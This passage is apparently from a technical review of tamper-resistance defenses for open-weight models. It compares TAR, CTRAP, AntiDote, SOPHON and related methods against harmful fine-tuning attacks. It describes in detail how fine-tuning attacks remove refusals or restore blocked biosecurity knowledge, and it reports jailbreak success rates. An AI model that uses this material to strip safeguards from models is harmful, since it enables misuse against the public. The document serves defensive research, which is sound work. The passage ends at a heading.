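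Language models normally pass through this stage at the start of training. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec et al., 2022) reports that after a few hundred updates, a model has learned to output the token frequencies of its training text but little about grammar or meaning. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) finds that models match the frequencies of single tokens first, then those of token pairs, before making more nuanced predictions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope et al., 2024) finds related evidence by testing Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, on artificial text with realistic frequencies of single tokens or pairs but no other structure. The models' loss on this text first fell, then rose as they came to rely on structure that it lacked.

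Frequencies also remain available to a fully trained model as something to fall back on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked at the last layer of models from several families, including Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2. The layer turns the model's final internal state into logits, and they found that a single direction in that state encodes the token frequencies. The model's prediction has the form

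```
p(token) ∝ frequency(token)^λ · (evidence from the preceding text)
```

where λ measures how far the state points along that direction. At λ = 0 the frequencies have no influence, and at λ = 1 they count in full. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a passage, which destroys most of the information in the context, λ stayed high throughout. In ordinary text, it fell quickly as the context became more informative.

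An attacker who starts from uniform outputs could therefore gain up to 5 or 6 nats by changing one number in the same way at every position. The gradient from every batch would favor this change, so AdamW should find it easily. A defender that maximizes entropy resists the change during the simulated attack, because predicting token frequencies lowers entropy to about 6 or 7 nats. This resistance may have worn off after about 200 steps in the longer attack.

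### Why the loss might stay there

Frequencies could explain the height of the plateau but not its length, because ordinary models soon move on to more complex patterns. A clue comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), which trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on simple tasks such as adding neighboring numbers. The loss stalled, then dropped suddenly. During the stall, the models tended to repeat the same token, and their internal states at different positions became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two states point in exactly the same direction).

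Parallel states would make it hard for an attacker to get past token frequencies. With h_n for the final internal state at position n, the attacker's gradient on the last layer's weights W is

```
gradient on W = Σ_n (p_n − y_n) · h_nᵀ
```

If all the states are nearly the same vector h, the predictions are nearly the same too, and the sum becomes N · (p̄ − f) · hᵀ. Once the model predicts the token frequencies, p̄ equals f and the gradient on this layer vanishes. The gradients at individual positions' logits are still large, but they cancel in the sum. To make further progress, the attacker has to change the earlier layers so that the states differ between positions again.

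Gopalani and Hu found that the bottleneck in their small models was attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use for a prediction. Strengthening the correct attention pattern tenfold from the start of training lowered the peak similarity from 0.95 to 0.6 and shortened the stall, while weakening it lengthened the stall. If TAR disrupts attention on the blocked subject, the attacked model would have trouble using the context and would have to rely on frequencies. Nobody has reported looking for this in a TAR model. Unlike the small models, a TAR model has attention layers that have been through full pretraining.

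The parallel states also appear early in the pretraining of large models, but they don't last. In OLMo-2, a seven-billion-weight language model, Gopalani and Hu found that the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. A fine-tuning attacker takes much smaller steps than pretraining does, so a plateau of 800 steps could partly reflect slow relearning. In the small models, attention improved while the loss barely moved, so a flat loss doesn't show that the attacker's training has no effect on the weights.

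The entropy after step 200 would help to distinguish these explanations. If the attacked model accurately predicts token frequencies, its entropy equals its cross-entropy, and both should settle at around 7 nats. If its entropy fell far below the loss, the model would be confidently wrong, and token frequencies wouldn't explain why the attacker couldn't correct it. Tamirisa and colleagues plot the entropy for the whole attack but discuss only the first 200 steps.

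## What else can the defender ask of the attacked model?

Raising entropy suits defenses that block knowledge, since random tokens are a good outcome for the defender. It suits refusals less well, because a developer who releases a chat model wants it to decline harmful requests in plain words, and neither the cross-entropy nor the entropy of harmful text measures whether it does. Several defenses therefore specify the output that the attacked model should produce or prefer.

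### Scoring a refusal against a harmful answer

To protect refusals, TAR uses direct preference optimization (DPO) as its tamper-resistance loss. Developers commonly use DPO to train chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred answer s is a refusal, and the rejected answer h complies with the same harmful request. The loss compares the current model with a fixed reference model:

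```
Δ_s = log p(s) − log p_ref(s)
Δ_h = log p(h) − log p_ref(h)

L_DPO = −log σ( β · (Δ_s − Δ_h) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

Δ_s is the refusal's gain in log probability over the reference model, Δ_h is the harmful answer's gain, and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when Δ_s and Δ_h are equal, 5.01 when Δ_h is 5 nats larger, and 0.007 when Δ_s is 5 nats larger.

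Tamirisa and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and use its original weights as the reference. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps on the rejected answers in a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. The defender computes the DPO loss at points during the attack, using separate pairs of refusals and harmful answers.

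The outer loop ran for 100 steps, compared with 750 for blocked knowledge. The tamper-resistance weight λ was 0.1 and the retain weight was 1. This λ isn't directly comparable with the value of 4 that TAR used for biosecurity, because the DPO and entropy losses have different scales.

During training, Tamirisa and colleagues tracked the win rate, the share of pairs in which the attacked model prefers the refusal. By the end of training, the win rate stayed close to 1 throughout the simulated attack.

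### Why the attacker's loss can still fall

The win rate can stay flat while the attacker's loss falls. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens and the reference model has a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token on it. Early in the attack, the attacked model's loss is 10 nats per token. Later, it has fallen to 3, but the refusal's log-probability is 5 nats higher than under the reference model. With β = 1, the DPO loss is practically zero at the early point and 0.007 at the later one. The defender therefore has almost no incentive to prevent the fall, whereas an entropy loss would normally reflect it.

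The preference does set a lower limit on the attacker's loss. A refusal's probability can't exceed 1, so if the reference model gives it a log probability of −12, it can gain at most 12 nats. As long as the model prefers the refusal, the harmful answer can't gain more than that either. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.12 nats per token, so the attacker's loss on this answer stays above 2.88. The limit is therefore close to the original chat model's loss, and DPO gives the defender almost no reward for a plateau above it. The limit also applies only to answers on which the preference holds, which may not include those in the attacker's data.

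Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO loss doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss, and Zloczower and colleagues repeat the point in their survey.

### How well the refusals held

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with five attacks, each making ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. At their batch sizes, that is roughly 170 steps in four attacks and 340 in the fifth. They then tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on each model. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability that a language model grades from 1 to 10.

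| Defense | Underlying model | MT-Bench before attack | Jailbreak success before attack, percent | Jailbreak success after attack, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Representation Rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
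| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 |

Representation Rerouting and RepNoise change the model's internal activations on harmful inputs, and R2D2 trains the model against automatically generated jailbreak prompts. None of the three methods simulates fine-tuning. The paper's main text gives 61.7 percent for TAR after the attacks, but both results tables give 63.9 percent.

TAR had the lowest jailbreak success after fine-tuning, 8.6 points below ordinary refusal training, but nearly two thirds of the jailbreaks still worked. The defense also more than doubled the released model's jailbreak success before any fine-tuning and lowered its conversational ability by 1.8 points. An attacker who can get harmful answers with a prompt doesn't need to fine-tune the model. Tamirisa and colleagues write that jailbreak success before fine-tuning was not their priority, and they suggest combining TAR with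 a strong initial safeguard such as Representation Rerouting.

The TAR model's weakness at release may come partly from a step after the outer loop, when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it for another 100 steps on general instructions to restore some of its conversational ability. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as Zloczower and colleagues note.

The gap between a win rate near 1 and a jailbreak success rate of 63.9 percent has several possible causes. The test attacks ran longer than the simulated ones and used different data, and only the test used jailbreak prompts. The win rate also compares only two fixed answers, so a model can prefer a particular refusal to a particular harmful answer and still be most likely to write a third answer, which may also be harmful.

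### Training the model to collapse

*CTRAP* instead tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability to learn. This approach is based on a test in which versions of Llama-2-7B protected by unlearning were fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples. Unlearning slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models were roughly as harmful as an unprotected one. *CTRAP* attributes this to the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact.

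Their collapse loss rewards the model for predicting one fixed token e, the word "error", at every position of ordinary dialogue:

```
L_collapse(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ_t log p_θ( e | text before position t )

min over θ:   L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse( θ − α · g ),   where g = ∇L_harmful(θ)
```

T is the number of tokens in the answer, g is the gradient of the harmful loss, and α sets the length of the single simulated step. L_align is the loss on refusals and helpful answers at the released weights. Both λ and α were 0.1 in the main experiments.

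The collapse loss is ordinary cross-entropy with "error" as the correct token at every position, so its gradient shrinks as the defender succeeds. A model that always predicts "error" has near-zero entropy, which is the opposite of what TAR aims for on blocked knowledge.

CTRAP's developers use the same 5,000 helpful conversations for both terms. The defender therefore trains the model to answer them normally at the released weights and to answer "error" one harmful step away. A first-order approximation shows how both can hold:

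```
L_collapse( θ − α · g )  ≈  L_collapse(θ) − α · ( g · ∇L_collapse(θ) )
```

The first term on the right stays high because the released model answers normally. The defender can lower the whole expression by aligning the harmful gradient with the gradient of the collapse loss, so that any step that teaches harmful answers also makes "error" more likely. CTRAP needs the model's behavior to change sharply in the harmful direction, whereas Booster weakens the harmful gradient.

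The main tests, like Booster's, assume a fine-tuning service. The attacker fine-tunes with LoRA for 20 passes over the harmful examples, and a moderation model judges the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful instructions. The table gives the percentage of question-and-answer pairs judged harmful for Gemma-2-9B.

| Harmful examples | Attack steps | Ordinary refusal training | Negative preference optimization | CTRAP |
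|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 400 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 600 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 800 | 58.2 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 11.3 |

CTRAP did much better than either alternative once the attack passed 200 steps, although its harmful share had begun to rise by the end. Averaged over the five attack sizes, it lowered the harmful share from 34.2 to 10.4 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 22.4 to 1.5 percent in Qwen2-7B. It had little effect on honest fine-tuning. Average accuracy on sentiment classification was 93.7 percent with CTRAP and 93.0 percent with ordinary refusal training, and average accuracy on mathematics problems was 40.7 percent with both.

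Comparisons with other defenses in the paper need some caution because the scores for Booster and RepNoise on Gemma-2-9B are swapped between two tables, and two other baselines have the same scores as each other in every column of another table.

The defense also depends on careful tuning. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 2.2 percent at the default settings. It rose to 12.2 percent with α at 0.01 and to 10.8 percent with α at 0.5. Changing λ in either direction also raised it, to 6.0 percent at 0.01 and 12.2 percent at 1.

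A low harmful score doesn't prove that the model has collapsed, since a refusal and a string of "error" tokens can both count as harmless. *CTRAP* shows one answer from an attacked model that starts normally and then repeats "error". It also plots a "collapse loss" that rises during harmful fine-tuning, although the loss in its formula should fall as the model outputs "error" more often. The plot may show the loss on ordinary dialogue instead.

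Outputting "error" everywhere could be as easy to undo as the single meaningless token in the earlier example. CTRAP predicts a deeper collapse, because a model that always outputs "error" no longer needs useful internal representations. Its main measurements, harmful answers and accuracy after honest fine-tuning, can't show whether the collapse is deeper. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP for longer, one model became much more harmful and lost only part of its general ability.

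### Keeping an image model's protection

The defender can also require the attacked model to stay useful. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) applies this requirement to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image generator. Artists can make their pictures harder for a generator to edit by adding a barely visible disturbance before publishing them. Kang and colleagues train the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, to reconstruct these protected pictures as high-contrast patterns and other pictures normally.

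The attacker fine-tunes the released autoencoder to reconstruct protected pictures as their clean originals. The defender's training loss has one part for the released weights θ and another for the attacked weights ψ:

```
L(θ) = L_pres(θ) + λ · [ L_prot(ψ) + L_gap(ψ) + L_fid(ψ) ]
```

Before any attack, L_pres preserves the protection and the normal reconstructions. On the attacked weights, L_prot rewards the model for still turning protected pictures into their patterns, L_gap penalizes reconstructions that come within a set margin of the clean picture, and L_fid rewards faithful reconstruction of unprotected pictures.

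The simulated attack has only three to five steps, but in the main version it starts from weights that a longer attack has already changed. The defender simulates that longer attack once per pass over the training data, records the change in the weights, and reuses it, much as PATCHER reuses its attack vector.

The table compares this version with two others. Protection is the perceptual difference between an edit of the protected picture and an edit of the clean one, so higher is better; an ordinary autoencoder scores 0.225. Fidelity, in decibels, measures how closely the released autoencoder reproduces the original one's output on unprotected pictures.

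| Training | Protection before attack | Protection after 20 passes | Fidelity before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated attack | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 |
| Short simulated attack | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 |
| Short attack starting from a longer one | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 |

Without the longer attack, one pass over the attacker's 73 paintings removed the protection. With it, most of the protection survived 20 passes, but fidelity on ordinary pictures fell by 5.2 decibels, which means the squared error was about 3.3 times as large.

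Removing the gap term, L_gap, improved fidelity by only 0.3 decibels and cut protection after the attack from 0.622 to 0.161, below the score of an ordinary autoencoder. This is probably because L_prot measures distance from the pattern, while the attacker succeeds by getting close to the clean picture. A reconstruction can be far from both, and only L_gap directly penalizes closeness to the clean picture.

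Kang and colleagues cautiously describe the gain as a delay on a single consumer graphics card. A second run kept a protection score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. The attacker retrained only the encoder, although the defense also changes part of the decoder, and no attack was designed specifically to break the defense. When the attack continues past 20 passes, the defended model's edits degrade into texture, which the protection score can't distinguish from the intended pattern.

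### Generated attacks instead of fine-tuning

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) again uses preferences between answers, but replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. This attacker takes the defended model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA patch meant to make the model comply.

The two sides take turns. The defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork learns to make the patched model prefer the harmful answer. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender learns to make the patched model prefer the refusal. The defender's loss is

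```
L_safe = −log σ( log p_patched(s) − log p_patched(h) )

L_defender = L_safe + 0.8 · L_CE + 0.3 · L_KL
```

L_CE is cross-entropy on useful tasks, and L_KL keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. The defender computes both without the patch, so the attack can't disturb the gradients that preserve ability.

L_safe is DPO with β = 1 and no reference model, which saves memory but can make the loss sensitive to the length of the answers. Suppose the patched model has a cross-entropy of 5 nats per token on a 20-token refusal and 1.5 nats per token on a 200-token harmful answer. The total log probability is −100 for the refusal and −300 for the harmful answer, so L_safe is practically zero even though the model predicts the harmful text much better. If the defender averages the log probabilities over tokens instead, the loss is 3.53. Sanyal and colleagues don't specify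 which they use. TAR's version reduces this problem by comparing each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model.

Generating a patch takes much less compute than fine-tuning a copy, and the defender can differentiate through the patch instead of relying on the first-order approximation. However, the defender might learn to give the hypernetwork misleading activations without becoming harder to fine-tune. Retraining the hypernetwork in alternate phases should limit this problem, much as MLAC keeps adapting its attacker. But a generated patch is still a single small change, whereas a real attacker can keep training all the weights.

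Sanyal and colleagues report harmful scores up to 78 percent lower than with ordinary refusal training, and a loss of less than 0.5 percent on tests of general ability. They tested ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights against 52 attacks, which included jailbreak prompts and manipulation of the model's activations as well as changes to the weights. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence about resistance to fine-tuning.

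The table shows what the defender trains the attacked model to do. An entry of "nothing" means the defender computes no loss on those inputs after the simulated attack, though it may compute one at the released weights.

| Defense | On harmful inputs | On benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TAR for blocked knowledge | Spread probability evenly over all tokens | Nothing |
| TAR for refusal | Prefer a refusal to a harmful answer | Nothing |
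| CTRAP | Nothing; harmful data only set the direction of the step | Predict "error" at every position |
| Image protection, from Kang and colleagues | Turn protected pictures into patterns and stay away from the clean originals | Reconstruct unprotected pictures faithfully |
| AntiDote | Prefer a refusal to a harmful answer under a generated patch | Nothing |

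## How is the defense balanced against the model's useful abilities?

A defender could make a model resist any attack by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would be useless. Tamirisa and colleagues use this example to explain why a defense must also preserve general ability. The retain loss does this, and published methods differ in how they compute it and combine it with the tamper-resistance loss.

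### What the retain loss compares

The simplest retain loss is the ordinary training loss. MLAC, from Henderson and colleagues, uses cross-entropy on one desired task. This protects only that task, which is enough for a small classifier with a single use. A general-purpose language model has too many uses to list, so its developer has to choose a sample of text to represent them all.

For the biosecurity version of TAR, the sample combines general instructions with passages from biology-related text that another language model had labeled as not about cell biology. Including text so close to the blocked subject should help confine the damage to that subject. The sample must also exclude the blocked subject itself. In the first release of TAR, the instruction data contained a significant amount of text from the blocked subject, so the retain loss trained the model on knowledge that the tamper-resistance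 loss was meant to block. This left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. The vulnerability disappeared after Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings.

TAR's retain loss has two parts, which the defender averages over retained texts x:

```
L_retain(θ) = CE(θ; x) + ‖ h_θ(x) − h_ref(x) ‖²
```

CE is cross-entropy, and h_θ(x) is the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The second term is the squared distance between these states and those of a frozen reference model. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so it could stay low even if the model's internal processing changed a great deal. The distance term penalizes such changes, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that it helped preserve general accuracy.

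However, they describe the reference model in two ways. Their equation uses the model after the initial safeguard, which is where the outer loop starts, while their algorithm uses the original model. The choice matters because the safeguard reduces the model's general ability somewhat. If the safeguarded model is the reference, the distance starts at zero, and the term later pulls the hidden states back toward a model that has already lost some ability. If the original model is the reference, the distance starts above zero, and reducing it can restore some of that ability.

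Another common choice is the KL divergence between the predictions of a frozen copy and those of the current model:

```
L_KL = KL( p_ref ‖ p )

gradient at the logit of token i:   p_i − p_ref,i
```

Suppose the frozen copy gives 60 percent to one plausible next word and 30 percent to another, the current model still agrees with it, and the text contains the second word. Cross-entropy pushes that word's logit up with a strength of 0.7, while the KL loss doesn't push at all. The KL loss acts only when the defender's other updates have moved the model's predictions away from the copy's, and it can't make the model better than the copy. Cross-entropy keeps training the model on the text, so it can repair earlier damage.

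A frozen copy also takes up memory. The unlearning method LLMU originally used a KL loss of this kind, but Tamirisa and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy to fit their hardware and report comparable performance. AntiDote uses both losses. Booster's objective has no retain loss for general ability, only a loss on refusals.

### Taking turns instead of adding

Deng and colleagues first state SOPHON's goal as a constrained problem. The defender suppresses the restricted task as far as possible, provided that the loss on the original task rises by less than a fixed tolerance:

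```
average over original data of  max( 0, L(θ) − L(θ_original) )  <  tolerance
```

The constraint keeps damage to the model's useful abilities within a set tolerance, however much the defender gains from suppression. But constrained problems are hard to solve for neural networks, so the defender replaces the constraint with a weighted sum of the losses for suppression and useful abilities, then approximates that sum by alternating between the two losses.

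By default, SOPHON makes one suppression update with a learning rate of 0.0003, then one ordinary training update with a learning rate of 0.0005, and repeats the pair 800 times. The algorithm doesn't use the weight from the sum. Both updates use Adam, which rescales gradients, so the size of each update depends much more on its learning rate than on the size of its loss. The defender therefore sets the balance through the two learning rates and the number of updates of each kind.

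This worked well for images. The protected classifier kept nearly all its accuracy on its original task, and the protected diffusion model's error on its original pictures rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. But the classifier's original task had fewer than 13,000 training pictures, few enough for a defender to rehearse all of them during training. The developer of a language model can rehearse only a tiny part of what the model has learned. SOPHON-AR, which alternates in the same way, lost nearly all its general ability.

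### Why a fixed weight needs a loss with a limit

TAR adds its two losses with fixed weights. For biosecurity, the entropy term has a weight of 4, so it can lower the total loss by at most 4 × 11.76, or about 47.

The table gives the total for some imaginary models, where lower is better for the defender. It assumes that an ordinary model has an entropy and cross-entropy of 1.5 nats on all text, and it leaves out the hidden-state term. In the last row, the defender raises cross-entropy instead of entropy, without a clamp.

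| Model | Raised quantity after the attack | Cross-entropy on retained text | Total with a weight of 1 | Total with a weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Random only on the blocked subject | 11.76 | 1.5 | −10.3 | −45.5 |
| Random on everything | 11.76 | 11.76 | 0 | −35.3 |
| Useless on everything, cross-entropy unclamped | 100 | 11.76 | −88.2 | −388.2 |

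With an entropy loss, the selective model scores best at a weight of 1 or 4, beating the ruined model by 10.3 both times. The entropy term can't improve once the outputs on the blocked subject are random, so only the retain loss then separates the two models. A high weight is still risky before the outputs become random. At a weight of 4, the ruined model, which is random on everything, scores much better than an unprotected one, so a defender who can't find the selective solution has an incentive to accept a ruined model. At a weight of 1, the ruined model scores no better than the unprotected one.

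Without a limit, the useless model in the last row ranks above the selective one because its harmful cross-entropy is so high. Ruining the retained text adds a penalty of 10.3 nats, but the objective still improves if harmful cross-entropy rises by more than 10.3 divided by the weight. Lowering the weight to 0.01 only raises that threshold to about 1,000 nats. Since cross-entropy has no maximum, no fixed weight guarantees that further damage to useful abilities will stop improving the objective.

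A limit on the loss doesn't guarantee a good balance, though. MLAC-AR's clamped loss still reduced general accuracy by 18 points in biosecurity. The right weight also depends on the units of each loss, so a weight that works for one method can't be assumed to work for another. Tamirisa and colleagues set the weight of the retain loss to 700 for the unlearning method RMU and to 1 for TAR.

### What TAR costs

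Tamirisa and colleagues tested two weights for the tamper-resistance loss in biosecurity and trained models without one of TAR's two phases. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing scores 25 in every column.

| Model | General accuracy | Blocked subject before attack | Blocked subject after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
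| Outer loop alone | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Full method, weight of 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Full method, weight of 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by 4.7 points and general accuracy by 7.8 points. The paper describes the gain as nearly 10 percent, but its table doesn't support that.

The lower weight provided most of the protection. After the attacks, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above guessing on the blocked subject. A weight of 1 removed about two thirds of that margin and 11 percent of the model's general accuracy above guessing. A weight of 4 removed 78 percent of the margin and 30 percent of the general accuracy above guessing. A developer who wants people to use the model might well prefer the lower weight. However, the comparison covers only two weights. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the attacks with different random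 seeds, but they report no repeated training runs of the defense.

The initial safeguard alone lowered general accuracy by 7.6 points, and the outer loop with a weight of 4 lowered it by another 5.0. The initial safeguard also lowered accuracy on the blocked subject at release, but it gave almost no protection against fine-tuning.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. With a weight of 1, the full method ended 2.8 points above the safeguarded model it started from, so the outer loop can repair some of the safeguard's damage. This could happen with either reference model, because the cross-entropy part of the retain loss also restores ability. A gentler safeguard might also help. RMU brought accuracy on the blocked subject down to 31.2 percent, nearly as low as TAR's own safeguard did, while reducing accuracy elsewhere by only 1.5 points. Tamirisa and colleagues say that a defender can use various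 methods for the initial safeguard, but they don't report results for TAR with RMU.

TAR lost 12.6 points of general accuracy for biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. The biosecurity and cybersecurity versions used the same weight of 4, so the drop in accuracy must also depend on the subject, perhaps on how much the blocked text has in common with ordinary text.

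The test of general accuracy excludes subjects related to the blocked one, where the model is most likely to lose ability. It therefore doesn't show whether the biosecurity version can still answer ordinary biology questions, although its retain data include biology text.

### Measurements by other researchers

*TamperBench* independently tested TAR on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, where guessing scores about 10 percent. The weights TAR's developers published scored about 18 percent before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

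Part of the gap came from formatting. The TAR model failed to give a letter in 22 percent of its answers, often writing out one of the options instead, and the automatic grader counted these answers as wrong. When a language model graded the answers, the score rose to 24 percent. By that measure, the model lost about 60 percent of its accuracy above guessing, twice the 30 percent that Tamirisa and colleagues found for biosecurity on the easier MMLU. The comparison is rough because *TamperBench* doesn't specify which of TAR's published models it tested, so the two figures may describe different models.

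The researchers also applied several defenses themselves. CTRL rewrites training data and T-Vaccine trains for stability under small disturbances, but neither simulates a fine-tuning attack. TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR, simulates a single step.

| Defense | Underlying model | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent |
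| Booster, default settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell by 14 points |
| Booster, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fell by 8 points |
| TAR-V, default settings | Llama-3-8B | Fell by 13 points |
| TAR-V, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B | Fell by 7 points |

The same kind of collapse occurred when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same mix of data without CTRL's rewriting, so CTRL's low score isn't evidence against the defense itself. Any defense that trains a finished model further can do this kind of damage. A fair estimate of how much a defense itself reduces useful abilities therefore needs a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on similar data.

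Booster's drop is consistent with its good results on sentiment classification, because a model can lose a good deal of general knowledge and still learn a narrow task well. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy after the customer had fine-tuned the model for that task, whereas *TamperBench*'s developers tested the model's general knowledge at release. They note that T-Vaccine's original tests had the same limitation as Booster's.

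Tuning the settings reduced the loss of useful ability for five of the six combinations of defense and model, although the search only rewarded low harmfulness after a weak attack. This suggests that the default settings sacrificed more ability than necessary. Even the tuned defenses gave little protection in return for the lost ability, because every version of Booster and TAR-V failed against a full-strength attack.

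Low ability can also make a defense look safer than it is. The *TamperBench* harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as on whether the model refuses. Among undefended models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 after malicious attacks and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its harmful answers were worse. But after attacks, TAR's published model refused 38 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for its undefended counterpart, so poor answers can't explain all of its lower harmfulness.

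Other recent estimates of the damage to general ability are much lower. Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote lowers performance on tests of general ability by less than 0.5 percent. Glarou and Jaggi, who suppress a subject during pretraining, report that the general loss of their largest model rose by only 0.01 nats. Both figures come from the methods' developers.

### Honest fine-tuning

A defended model should also still be able to learn from harmless fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two TAR models on economics texts for two passes and measuring their accuracy on high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions.

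| TAR version | Economics before | Economics after | Blocked subject before | Blocked subject after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Chemical security | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Both models learned some economics, and the blocked knowledge stayed blocked. But the test didn't include an undefended model, so it can't show whether the TAR models learn economics as easily as an undefended one. The learning rate was also only a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. Honest users who train at a higher rate might find the model harder to adapt.

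Economics is also an easy case because it has little to do with biology or chemistry. A hospital or a university biology department would probably fine-tune on text much closer to the blocked subject.

The chemical and cybersecurity versions of TAR include harmless fine-tuning in the outer loop. Two of their six simulated attackers train only on retained data, and the defender rewards the model for keeping its outputs on the blocked subject random afterwards. This helps the safeguard survive harmless fine-tuning. However, the objective does not reward the model for learning the harmless data well, so the model keeps its ability to adapt only as a by-product.

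### What happens to general ability after an attack

TAR's retain loss applies only to the weights that the developer releases, and nothing in its objective rewards the attacked model for staying useful. Tamirisa and colleagues found that general accuracy after attacks was low whenever accuracy on the blocked subject was low. In preliminary experiments, many of the other safeguards kept high general accuracy after an attack. The paper gives no figures for either finding.

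They consider the loss acceptable because the defender doesn't need the attacked model to work. An attacker who wants a competent model has to preserve its abilities during the attack. This argument is reasonable when the person fine-tuning the model really is an attacker.

The argument is weaker for honest users. If a user's data happen to include text from the blocked subject, the fine-tuned model could perform poorly at everything. Such users would have to filter their data, though they might not know what the developer blocked. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the method harder to use in practice, and they suggest preserving general accuracy after attacks as future work. They don't measure how much text from the blocked subject it takes to cause the damage. A defender could address the problem by adding a retain loss on the attacked weights, as Kang and colleagues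 do for images, whereas CTRAP deliberately trains the attacked model to collapse.

An attacker can also try to repair the model's other abilities by including harmless text in the training. In two of the test attacks on TAR, 40 percent of the training steps used the blocked subject and 60 percent used harmless text. Accuracy on the blocked subject averaged only 29.7 percent after these attacks. This would be strong evidence that the blocked knowledge was hard to recover if the harmless training had restored the models' other abilities, but that isn't clear without their general accuracy. The models may simply have become bad at everything.

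Attacks can also ruin undefended models. *TamperBench* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful data and selected the training settings that produced the most harmful answers, regardless of general ability. The model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent. To exclude models broken by the attack, *TamperBench* counts an attack as successful only if MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by no more than 10 percent relative to the model's score before the attack. Because each model is compared with its own earlier score, an attacked TAR model can pass with about 16 percent, while the undefended model scores 45 percent.

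## Does a flat loss mean the harmful ability cannot be recovered?

A loss plateau records how one attack went. A developer who sees one could draw conclusions of very different strength from it:

- The loss is flat for a given attack. An attacker with this data, this optimizer and this many steps made no progress.
- The harmful ability is costly to recover. Even the cheapest attack that anyone could find would take many steps.
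- The ability is gone. An attacker would do just as well to start from a model that never had it.

The conclusions differ in which attacks count. Let τ(θ; A) be the number of steps attack A takes to reduce the harmful loss of the released weights θ to a chosen threshold. Let θ_never be the weights of a similar model that never learned the blocked subject.

```
flat for attack A up to step T:   τ(θ; A) > T
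costly to recover:                min over A of τ(θ; A) is large
gone:                             min over A of τ(θ; A) ≥ min over A of τ(θ_never; A)
```

A 1,000-step plateau shows that τ is above 1,000 for the attack that produced it. It sets no lower limit on the minimum τ across attacks, because another attack may be much faster. A single successful attack does set an upper limit. Failed attacks can only make it more plausible that recovery is slow, and they are stronger evidence when they differ from the attacks the defender simulated.

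Showing that the ability is gone would also require a comparison with a model that never had it. Tamirisa and colleagues make no such comparison for TAR and don't claim that the knowledge is gone. They write that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and that developers can't take back released weights, so they see tamper resistance as a supplement to other protections.

### TAR's average over many attacks

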